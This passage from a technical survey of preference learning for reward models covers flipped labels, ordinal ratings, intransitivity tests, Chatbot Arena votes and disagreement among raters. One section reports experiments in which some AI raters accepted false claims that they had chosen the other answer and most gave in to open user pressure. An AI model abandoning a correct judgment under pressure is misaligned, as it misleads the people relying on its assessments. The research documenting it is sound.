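Another option is to put the flips inside the choice probability, as Christiano and colleagues did. The loss that Wang and colleagues propose is

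−log[ (exp(g) + k) / (exp(g) + 1) ],

where g is now the model's own reward gap in favour of the recorded winner. Apart from a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the data would record this answer, flips included. When the model strongly disagrees with a record, the push on the gap fades to nothing, as if the record were a probable flip. Under the ordinary loss, strong disagreement produces the largest push.

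Wang and colleagues also prove that assuming too high a flip rate does no harm if every true preference is certain. When preferences are uncertain, it can distort the learned reward, which matters because nobody knows the true rate. For example, if raters really prefer a 75% of the time and make no errors, assuming a flip rate of 20% turns this into a 92% preference and more than doubles the reward gap.

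### Tests of the corrections in 2026

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They used each model to pick the best of 20 answers, and had GPT-5 compare the pick with an ordinary answer from the starting model. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the picks won 75.5% of the time on average under the ordinary loss, 75.7% under the correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and 79.4% under the new loss.

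The differences were larger for DPO, which reached 71.4% with the ordinary loss, 84.7% with the older correction and 85.9% with the new one. IPO, which does not model flips, reached 81.8%, so much of the improvement over the ordinary DPO loss may come from something other than modelling flips.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead tries to find the individual answers that are wrong. It gives each comparison a weight w and sets the probability of the recorded answer to wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is that answer's Bradley-Terry probability. At w = 1 the answer counts as recorded, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as the opposite answer. The weight stays at 1 during training unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the recorded answer. Using one weight per rater, rather than one per comparison, gives Crowd-BT, a 2013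 method for raters of uneven reliability.

A language model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on about 20,000 comparisons, and a separate reward model was used to compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the two sets of answers are equally good. Label smoothing and the known-rate correction were both given the true flip rate.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
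|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Known-rate correction | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The known-rate correction recovered part of the loss, and label smoothing made things worse. The last two methods, reliability weights and PLC-DPO, adjust each comparison separately and didn't deteriorate at all. It's unclear whether they succeeded by finding flips. Reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped answers, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and correct answers alike and did just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when there were no flips.

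Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped answers. If we know the true reward gap d of a pair, see one recorded answer, and consider it equally likely beforehand that the answer was flipped or not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)). When the gap is small, a flipped answer looks almost the same as an honest one, so the error rate is 50% for a gap of 0, compared with 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5.

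Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires every reward gap to be somewhat larger than log n. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is about 9.9, and a gap of that size corresponds to a 99.995% probability of preferring the higher-reward option. No real dataset consists only of such easy pairs. The corrected losses avoid this limit because they correct for flips on average, which doesn't require identifying the wrong answers.

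### "Equal" and graded answers

Some of the noise on close calls comes from forcing raters to choose. Many datasets let them say that two responses are about equal, or that one is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats these ratings as ordered categories. In this model, the rater perceives the reward gap plus random noise, and thresholds on that scale determine which rating she gives.

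With the same logistic noise as Bradley-Terry, the probability that the perceived gap exceeds a threshold t is σ(gap − t). The probability of a category is the difference between two such probabilities. If the thresholds are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the rater's answers are distributed as follows.

| True gap | a much better | a slightly better | Equal | b slightly better | b much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
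| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 73% | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Training fits the thresholds together with the reward. Developers previously chose the corresponding numbers by hand. Meta, for example, set margins for Llama 2 this way. Other developers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, or assigned each category a probability such as 0.75 or 0.95. None of these methods gives the probability that a rater will choose each answer.

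Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with all three recipes on two datasets with seven categories. The version with symmetric thresholds was more accurate than every recipe in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, which is a modest advantage. It was clearly better at predicting how strong a preference was. Its prediction was within one category of the rater's answer on 72.5% of 448 held-out comparisons, compared with at most 48.7% when thresholds were fitted afterwards to reward models trained by the older recipes.

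Learning the thresholds also makes the model robust to some kinds of error. When the researchers shifted every label by one category, performance hardly changed, because the thresholds moved too. When they replaced a quarter of the labels at random, the model still performed as well as one trained on clean data.

Using one set of thresholds for everybody assumes that raters mean the same thing by "slightly better". In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out that people who agree on which answer is better may still score it inconsistently. They propose asking raters which of two preferences is stronger, which doesn't require a rating scale. If a rater says her preference for a over b is stronger than her preference for c over d, then r(a) − r(b) should exceed r(c) − r(d). In tests with labels computed from AI scores, one version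 of the method was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest alternative at predicting held-out preferences. Its accuracy improved on weak preferences but fell somewhat on strong ones.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to single answers. Its reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings, so a wide distribution can represent uncertainty or disagreement.

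### Choice blindness and corrupted labels

All these methods assume that the rater had a preference before any error occurred. Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when someone secretly replaces their choice with the option they rejected, a phenomenon called choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers.

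Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. Four of these pages per person instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

| What the written explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
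|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

For example, one participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then saw a different one that described Lucifer as a planet. They praised the second explanation for being specific and accurate.

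The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because the swap happened after the choice and ordinary data collection involves no such swaps. AI raters, with manual checks, found that a third of the explanations also fitted the original choice, so these people remembered their reasons even though they didn't object. The experiment does show that asking raters to explain a recorded answer is a poor way to find recording errors. It also suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

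Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as raters. When told calmly but falsely that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some relied on rereading their own explanations to catch the error. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked on nearly all the models. When a user said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

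In a separate experiment, Wu tested how well reward models tolerate label error by training Bradley-Terry models on 160,800 comparisons, with the winner and loser swapped in up to half of them, and testing them on unaltered labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the training labels were swapped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 32.6%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, and did not reach chance until 50%.

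Constant flips should have roughly this effect. In theory, a flip rate of 25% halves a very small reward gap, and a rate of 19% halves the gap for a 90% preference, without changing which answer is ahead. A developer can compensate for a uniformly smaller reward by weakening the penalty for drift, so the halving is less serious than it sounds. The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal distorted gaps, which is a more serious problem.

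Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. Picking improved the answers less as corruption rose, and not at all at 50%. Yet every corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers to pick from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

The effect depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps left most of the reward signal intact, but swapping them on the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half the data was corrupted at random. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from pairs with small gaps.

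In close calls, it is also impossible to identify a flip from a single answer. Collecting more answers per pair helps, but slowly. If raters prefer option a 60% of the time and never flip, it takes about 65 answers to be 95% sure that the majority will favour a. With a flip rate of 20%, it takes about 185.

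## Checking whether a single score can explain the choices

Collecting several answers per pair also lets a developer check whether each option has a single score, as corrections for random error assume. Under Bradley-Terry with β set to 1, the log-odds of a over b are r(a) − r(b), those of b over c are r(b) − r(c), and those of c over a are r(c) − r(a). Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the three log-odds sum to zero. The same is true of any longer loop of compared pairs.

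Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can give one option a score of zero and find any other option's score by adding the log-odds along a path of comparisons between them. Every path gives the same total, because two paths with different totals would together form a loop whose sum isn't zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that, for any connected set of comparisons, choices fit one score per option exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

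### Why the absence of cycles isn't enough

If most raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, all three log-odds are positive and the choices fail the test. Choices can also fail without such a cycle. Suppose raters prefer a to b 75% of the time and b to c two thirds of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they should then prefer a to c 86% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the sum around the loop is 1.10 + 0.69 − 0.41 = 1.39. The majority preferences all fit the order a, b, c, but no set of scores produces these percentages.

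Researchers who study intransitive choice usually test weaker conditions. The table shows what each condition requires of the preference for a over c, given the preferences for a over b and b over c.

| Assumption | If a over b is 75% and b over c is 67% | If both are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The majorities follow one order (weak stochastic transitivity) | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Each answer follows some order, but the order can change between answers | At least 42% | At least 80% |
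| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75% | At least 90% |
| Bradley-Terry | Exactly 86% | Exactly 98.8% |

If a is preferred to b and b to c, strong stochastic transitivity requires the preference for a over c to be at least as strong as the stronger of those two preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) that this holds whenever each option has one score and the noise has the same distribution for every option, even if that distribution doesn't give the logistic curve.

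Choices that meet this condition but fail the loop test may still come from a single score with a different kind of noise. Random flips are an example, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. A developer who sees this pattern should try a different noise model before giving up on a single score.

Many datasets can't fail the test because they contain no loops. In a connected set of comparisons, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of options, plus one. Comparing ten answers in a chain gives no loops, while comparing all 45 pairs gives 36. A dataset with two answers per prompt has no loops, even if its raters' preferences are intransitive. Even with loops, a developer needs repeated judgments of each pair to estimate the log-odds.

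### What the fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on the data that guarantees Bradley-Terry. For each prompt, the process that creates the dataset must draw the winning answer and the losing answer independently, each from its own distribution. Call these distributions p₊ and p₋. The dataset then records a beating b with probability proportional to p₊(a)p₋(b), and b beating a with probability proportional to p₊(b)p₋(a). The odds are

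[p₊(a)/p₋(a)] / [p₊(b)/p₋(b)],

so the score of each answer is log(p₊/p₋).

Human comparisons rarely arise this way, because whether an answer wins depends on its opponent. They can still follow Bradley-Terry, but only if the choice probabilities happen to have the right form. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data, which pair a large model's answers with a small model's, do arise this way. In these data, an answer's score measures how much more likely the large model is to write it than the small model is.

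Training still converges when no set of scores fits the choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the usual loss leads to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. The closest model is the one with the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence over the compared pairs, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

When no scores fit the choices exactly, the closest model can rank the options wrongly. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer the better option in every pair, but they attend to some pairs more than others. The log-odds for A over B, A over C and B over C are in the ratio 1:1:5. If each option had a single score, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would sum to zero. Here they sum to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so no scores fit.

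When the log-odds are small, the closest model is approximately a least-squares fit to them. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted score of each option is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by three:

- A: (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (−1 + 5)/3 = 4/3
- C: (−1 − 5)/3 = −2

Adding 2 to each score to set C's to 0 gives 8/3 for A and 10/3 for B. The fit ranks B first because B beats C by a wide margin, even though A wins both its comparisons.

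The reversal also occurs when the log-odds are not small. With log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, the exact fit gives these predictions:

| Pair | Raters | Closest Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

More data of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain, but changing how often each pair appears could correct it. In the least-squares approximation, A and B tie if raters compare them twice as often as they compare either with C, and A ranks first if raters compare them more often than that. The choice of pairs affects only how quickly the estimates improve when Bradley-Terry holds, but it can also determine which option ranks first when the model fails.

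### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies the loop test to a public set of 57,477 of these votes on 64 chatbots. It removes ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remains has 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, and it contains 43 independent loops.

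Any table of log-odds splits into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that no scores can produce. The test measures the cyclic part's share of the total, using squared log-odds weighted by the number of votes. This share is 31% in the example with A, B and C, and was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

Chance alone produces some cyclic part because each pair has a limited number of votes. To measure this, the paper fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and uses it to simulate 2,000 datasets of the same size. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached the observed level in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008). The votes are therefore unlikely to have come from a Bradley-Terry model with one score per chatbot.

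The misfit is small, however. Using the best-fitting scores in place of the observed vote frequencies loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 bits after correcting for sampling noise. For scale, a fair coin toss carries one bit. The evidence of misfit comes from many small discrepancies rather than from any single triangle of chatbots. The result holds under different thresholds for the number of votes per pair, but counting ties as half wins raises the p-value to 0.06.

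The test is also weak evidence about individual answers, because each option is a chatbot and the votes pool many prompts and voters. Pooling can break the loop condition even if every voter follows Bradley-Terry on every prompt. Suppose three chatbots do equally well on half of all prompts, and on the other half each scores 4 units higher than the next. Averaged over all prompts, the best beats the second 74% of the time, and the second beats the third 74% of the time. Bradley-Terry would then require the best to beat the third 89% of the time, but it does so only 75% of the time.

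### Do individual people have cyclic preferences?

The classic evidence comes from Amos Tversky's experiments with gambles. One set of five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The chances in neighbouring gambles were so close that some people ignored the difference and took the larger prize. Between the two extremes the difference was obvious, and the same people took the better chance, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, concluded that such intransitivities are consistent and predictable under the right conditions.

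Later researchers have questioned this reading of the data. A person may have a consistent order of preference at every moment but change it over the course of an experiment. If she spends a third of her time with each of the orders abc, bca and cab, then two thirds of the time she prefers a to b, and likewise b to c and c to a. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she never held a cyclic preference. A group of people split equally among the three orders would produce the same percentages. According to Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Tversky's conclusion also remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference.

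Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that the results of many studies designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with a mixture of transitive orders. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment did not reproduce his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals did violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

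This dispute matters less for fitting a reward model than for psychology. A person whose majority choices form a cycle fails the loop test whether she holds a cyclic preference or switches between rankings. The explanation does affect the remedy, since a mixture of several reward functions could describe someone who switches.

### Cycles in the choices of AI raters

AI raters are easier to test because a developer can ask them about every pair. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a shortcut for counting cycles that dates from the 1940s. In any three options without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. So if n options have all met once and option i has won wᵢ comparisons, then

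number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

For example, four options with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins contain 4 − 2 = 2 cycles. A rater who tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average.

Measured rates are well below that but vary a lot. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four models compare summaries of the same document. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models on long answers to questions. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality.

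| Source | AI rater | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Brocai and Becker | All six, including GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% |

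The rates in the first four rows are for judgments of coherence. Gupta and Kumar stress that inconsistency was widespread despite these low averages, with between 33% and 67% of documents having at least one cycle, depending on the model and the criterion. This is partly because each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples, so even a 2% rate means about one cycle per document. But the cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. For one document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 30% of triples, a higher rate than expected from coin tossing.

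Brocai and Becker got rates of zero partly because they asked about each pair twice, swapping the positions of the two texts, and treated a changed answer as a tie. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were triples in which the rater judged a equal to b and b equal to c but preferred a to c. This can be reasonable if a is slightly better than b and b slightly better than c.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models about every pair of 50 items in four domains, from city populations to moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They compared the violations of strong stochastic transitivity with what noise around a single ranking would produce, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. The violations remained when they held the prompt and the presentation order fixed, so position doesn't explain them all. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice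 a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several orders often predicted the models' choices better than a single order did, but the number of orders varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture had effectively one order for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. The majority choices followed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of 12 for GPT-5.2, but only 13 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings. The two results are compatible, because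 Wasson and colleagues tested whether exact probabilities obey the rules for a mixture, while Chawla and colleagues tested which model predicts new choices better. Wasson and colleagues also read the probabilities from the first token of each reply, with reasoning turned off.

Averaging each model's choices over its 12 sets made four of the five models appear to have a consistent moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any of the individual sets. Averaging can therefore hide intransitivity as well as create it.

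Cycle rates are also an imperfect guide to a rater's quality. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that AI raters with more cycles had lower estimated reliability, with a correlation of 0.90. But in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), letting AI raters reason before answering made their pairwise choices both more accurate and more intransitive. A rater can also avoid cycles without having stable preferences, by picking a random order in each run and sticking to it. Pokharel and colleagues tested three models on deciding who should get help first in homelessness services and emergency rooms. Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

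Counting cycles also misses milder failures of the loop condition. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures these with a graded score, based on how far each pair's observed win rate in a triple is from the rate predicted from the other two pairs.

### Near-duplicates and third options

The loop test uses only pairs, so it can't check independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. This assumption has well-known counterexamples. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a person has no preference. With one path on each side, the Luce-Shepard rule gives each a probability of 50%. If we add nine nearly identical paths on the right, the rule gives the left path a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, even though the person still sees a choice between two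 sides.

The error affects what a robot learns from demonstrations. If the person goes left half the time, the rule can explain this only by giving the left-hand path a reward ln 10, or 2.3 units, higher than each path on the right. Bobu and colleagues designed their alternative to the Luce-Shepard rule for this problem. They divide the weight of each trajectory by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, including itself:

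P(a) ∝ exp(βr(a)) / Σ s(a, x),

where s(a, x) is 1 for identical trajectories and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Ten identical paths on the right then each get a tenth of the weight, so the two sides are again equally likely. In their user study, this rule explained people's behaviour better than the Luce-Shepard rule. It also led to more accurate inferences about rewards in simulations, and they applied it to a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. The developer has to choose the similarity measure, which means knowing in advance which differences between trajectories people care about.

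A third option can also change the odds between two others. In an example from *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 70% of people choose a sightseeing trip to Paris with free coffee and 30% choose one to London with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee, which is clearly worse than the other London trip, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Under Luce's axiom, a new option can only take shares away from the existing ones. The numbers are hypothetical, but psychologists have observed this decoy effect in many kinds of choice.

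If raters only ever see two options at a time, a decoy has no chance to influence them. The correction by Bobu and colleagues also makes no difference, because each option is as similar to the other as the other is to it, so the two corrections cancel. Independence still matters in three situations:

- Raters rank several answers, and the developer fits a Plackett-Luce model or splits the ranking into pairs.
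- The learner combines comparisons with demonstrations, which are choices from a very large set.
- The developer uses the fitted rewards to predict what people would choose from a longer list.

Near-duplicates can also make the loop test fail in pairwise comparisons. Suppose raters are indifferent between two very different answers, a and b. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a, 95% of raters may prefer the corrected version to the original, while only 52% prefer it to b. Under Bradley-Terry, both figures would have to be 95%. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model predicts that they prefer the corrected version to b 67% of the time, and b to the original 65% of the time. The fit therefore exaggerates the importance of the spelling mistake when the answers also differ in other ways.

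De Peuter and colleagues tested models in which the weight of each feature depends on the options on offer. The best of these predicted human choices better than Bradley-Terry on all four datasets, including one in which people saw only pairs of voting districts and picked the more compact one. On that dataset, its prediction loss was 4.5% lower than Bradley-Terry's. A single score might still explain those choices, because the Bradley-Terry baseline used a simple weighted sum of features. With only two options, letting the weights depend on the average features of the pair partly amounts to a more flexible score.

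### Models without a single score

A general preference model predicts the probability that a beats b without assigning a score to either. The most direct version is a network that reads both answers together, but ranking K answers this way takes on the order of K² runs. A cheaper method is to give each answer a list of numbers and combine the lists with a formula that changes sign when the answers trade places. With two numbers per answer, the log-odds of a over b can be

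a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second number is always 1, the log-odds reduce to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers are instead three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, each beats the next 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87), forming a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with two numbers per answer, this formula can't represent a fourth answer that beats all three members of a cycle. Using more numbers per answer only partly solves the problem. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward gap to the cyclic term, so one answer can beat all the others while those others form a cycle.

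Without scores, there may be no best answer to train towards. Nash learning instead trains towards a policy whose answers win at least half the time on average against any other policy's. In rock-paper-scissors, this policy picks each option a third of the time. In the example with A, B and C, it always picks A, which beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry ranks B first.

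In practice, the language model plays against itself. It writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. After many rounds, the average of the policies approaches the policy that no other can beat more than half the time. One possible objection is that this policy doesn't account for the size of a win. It favors an option that beats every rival 51% of the time over one that narrowly loses to that option but beats everything else 99% of the time.

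Huang and colleagues trained each kind of preference model on the same data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

With the larger base model, dropping the single score did not improve accuracy, and the hybrid improved it by less than one percentage point. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because removing one of the hybrid's design features sometimes raised its accuracy by more than half a point. On the part of the benchmark that tests answers of equal quality, the hybrid beat Bradley-Terry by one question out of 102 when both used the larger model.

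The differences were larger after the researchers used the preference models to train a language model. With the Gemma preference models, win rates on a set of difficult prompts, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, were 40.9% for Bradley-Terry, 42.1% for the general preference model and 46.8% for the full hybrid method. The last figure also reflects a new training schedule that emphasises the reward gap early and gradually brings in the cyclic term.

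Brocai and Becker suggest that intransitivity might do little harm to rankings because most inconsistencies occur between nearly equal options, where mistakes hardly affect the overall order. In their tests, Gemma 3 4B's choices were inconsistent in 27% of triples of school texts and GPT-5.4 nano's in about 11%, but the two models' rankings agreed with teachers about equally well. Across all models and both datasets, consistency on pairs with a large gap predicted ranking accuracy well (a correlation of 0.90). Intransitivity was less strongly correlated with accuracy (−0.61), and that correlation was not statistically significant, although with only 12 data points the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gupta and Kumar similarly found that reversing choices to remove cycles did not bring rankings closer to human ones.

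These results concern cycles and near-ties, so they don't rule out errors like the one in which Bradley-Terry ranks B above A. That example contains no cycle, and the error comes from B's large margin over C. A developer with repeated judgments of the same pairs can look for such cases by listing the pairs where the fitted model favours one option and most raters favour the other.

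## Combining raters who want different things

Most preference datasets pool answers from many people, who often disagree. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data with language models, measured agreement between raters on 300 prompts with two answers each. Human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, above the 60–75% that the paper gives for comparison, while AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Replacing people with AI raters therefore removes much of the disagreement from a dataset, whether or not that disagreement came from mistakes.

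If a share p of raters prefers one answer, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 80% on every pair means that about 89% of raters favour the same answer, and a rate of 60% means that about 72% do. The rate doesn't show whether the remaining raters made a mistake or wanted something else.

### Telling error from lasting disagreement

One answer each from anonymous raters can't settle this question, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. A 50–50 split, for example, can arise in at least three ways:

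| What lies behind the split | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself when asked again | Raters who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer a and half always prefer b | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but everyone must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same rater twice shows how often raters contradict themselves, and letting raters decline to choose identifies pairs on which they have no clear preference. Subtracting the rate at which one rater contradicts herself from the rate at which two raters disagree gives a measure of lasting disagreement. If two raters disagree on 20% of pairs and one rater contradicts herself on 12%, then 8 percentage points come from stable differences between people. The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of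 her first, so raters who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data and suggest collecting repeated answers on a small part of a dataset.

Evidence from real raters suggests that error explains only part of their disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues cite an analysis that often traced disagreement to unclear tasks, the style of the answers or a chatbot's refusal to help. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds differences in interpretation and values. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers and found that those who read less of an answer did not disagree more, which is mild evidence against carelessness as the cause. Rereading was associated with agreement, and long, looping reading paths with disagreement.

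Removing a few bad raters is unlikely to solve the problem either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's answers varied within a theme, relative to random answering. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly across people, with no separate cluster of unreliable raters. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement in a typical dataset comes from each cause.

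### A single reward ranks options by their average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions she received or her mood. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fit to data with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, the average rate at which an option beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

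The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every option any score. The proof uses the slope of the loss, which is the predicted probability minus the observed one. At the best fit, the slopes for each option's score add up to zero, so for every option a

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c), where both sums run over the other options c.

The fit therefore reproduces each option's total win rate, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides includes a itself in the left-hand sum, which then becomes the same increasing function of r(a) for every option. So an option with a higher win rate must have a higher score. A penalty on large scores doesn't change this order.

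This explains the earlier example in which Bradley-Terry ranked B first although most raters preferred A to each alternative. A won 60% of its comparisons on average, while B won 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%.

Win rates don't measure how strongly each rater prefers one option. Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0, while 20% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. If nobody makes errors, A wins 80% of comparisons, so the Luce-Shepard model gives A a higher reward than B, by ln 4 (about 1.39). But the average value across all raters is 2.0 for B and 0.8 for A.

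The comparisons don't reveal this problem, because everyone would give the same answers if the minority valued B at 2 instead of 10, yet B's average value would then be 0.4 and A would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such data. Raters' errors help a little, because raters err less often when the reward gap is larger. If all raters follow Bradley-Terry with β = 1, A still wins 58% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it wins only 47% and B gets the higher reward.

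Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money. Favouring the strongest preferences isn't always right either, and the researchers warn that catering to an extreme minority could be dangerous.

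If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and the noise meets some mild conditions, the fit does order options by average value. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about other content.

### Compromises, opponents and misreporting

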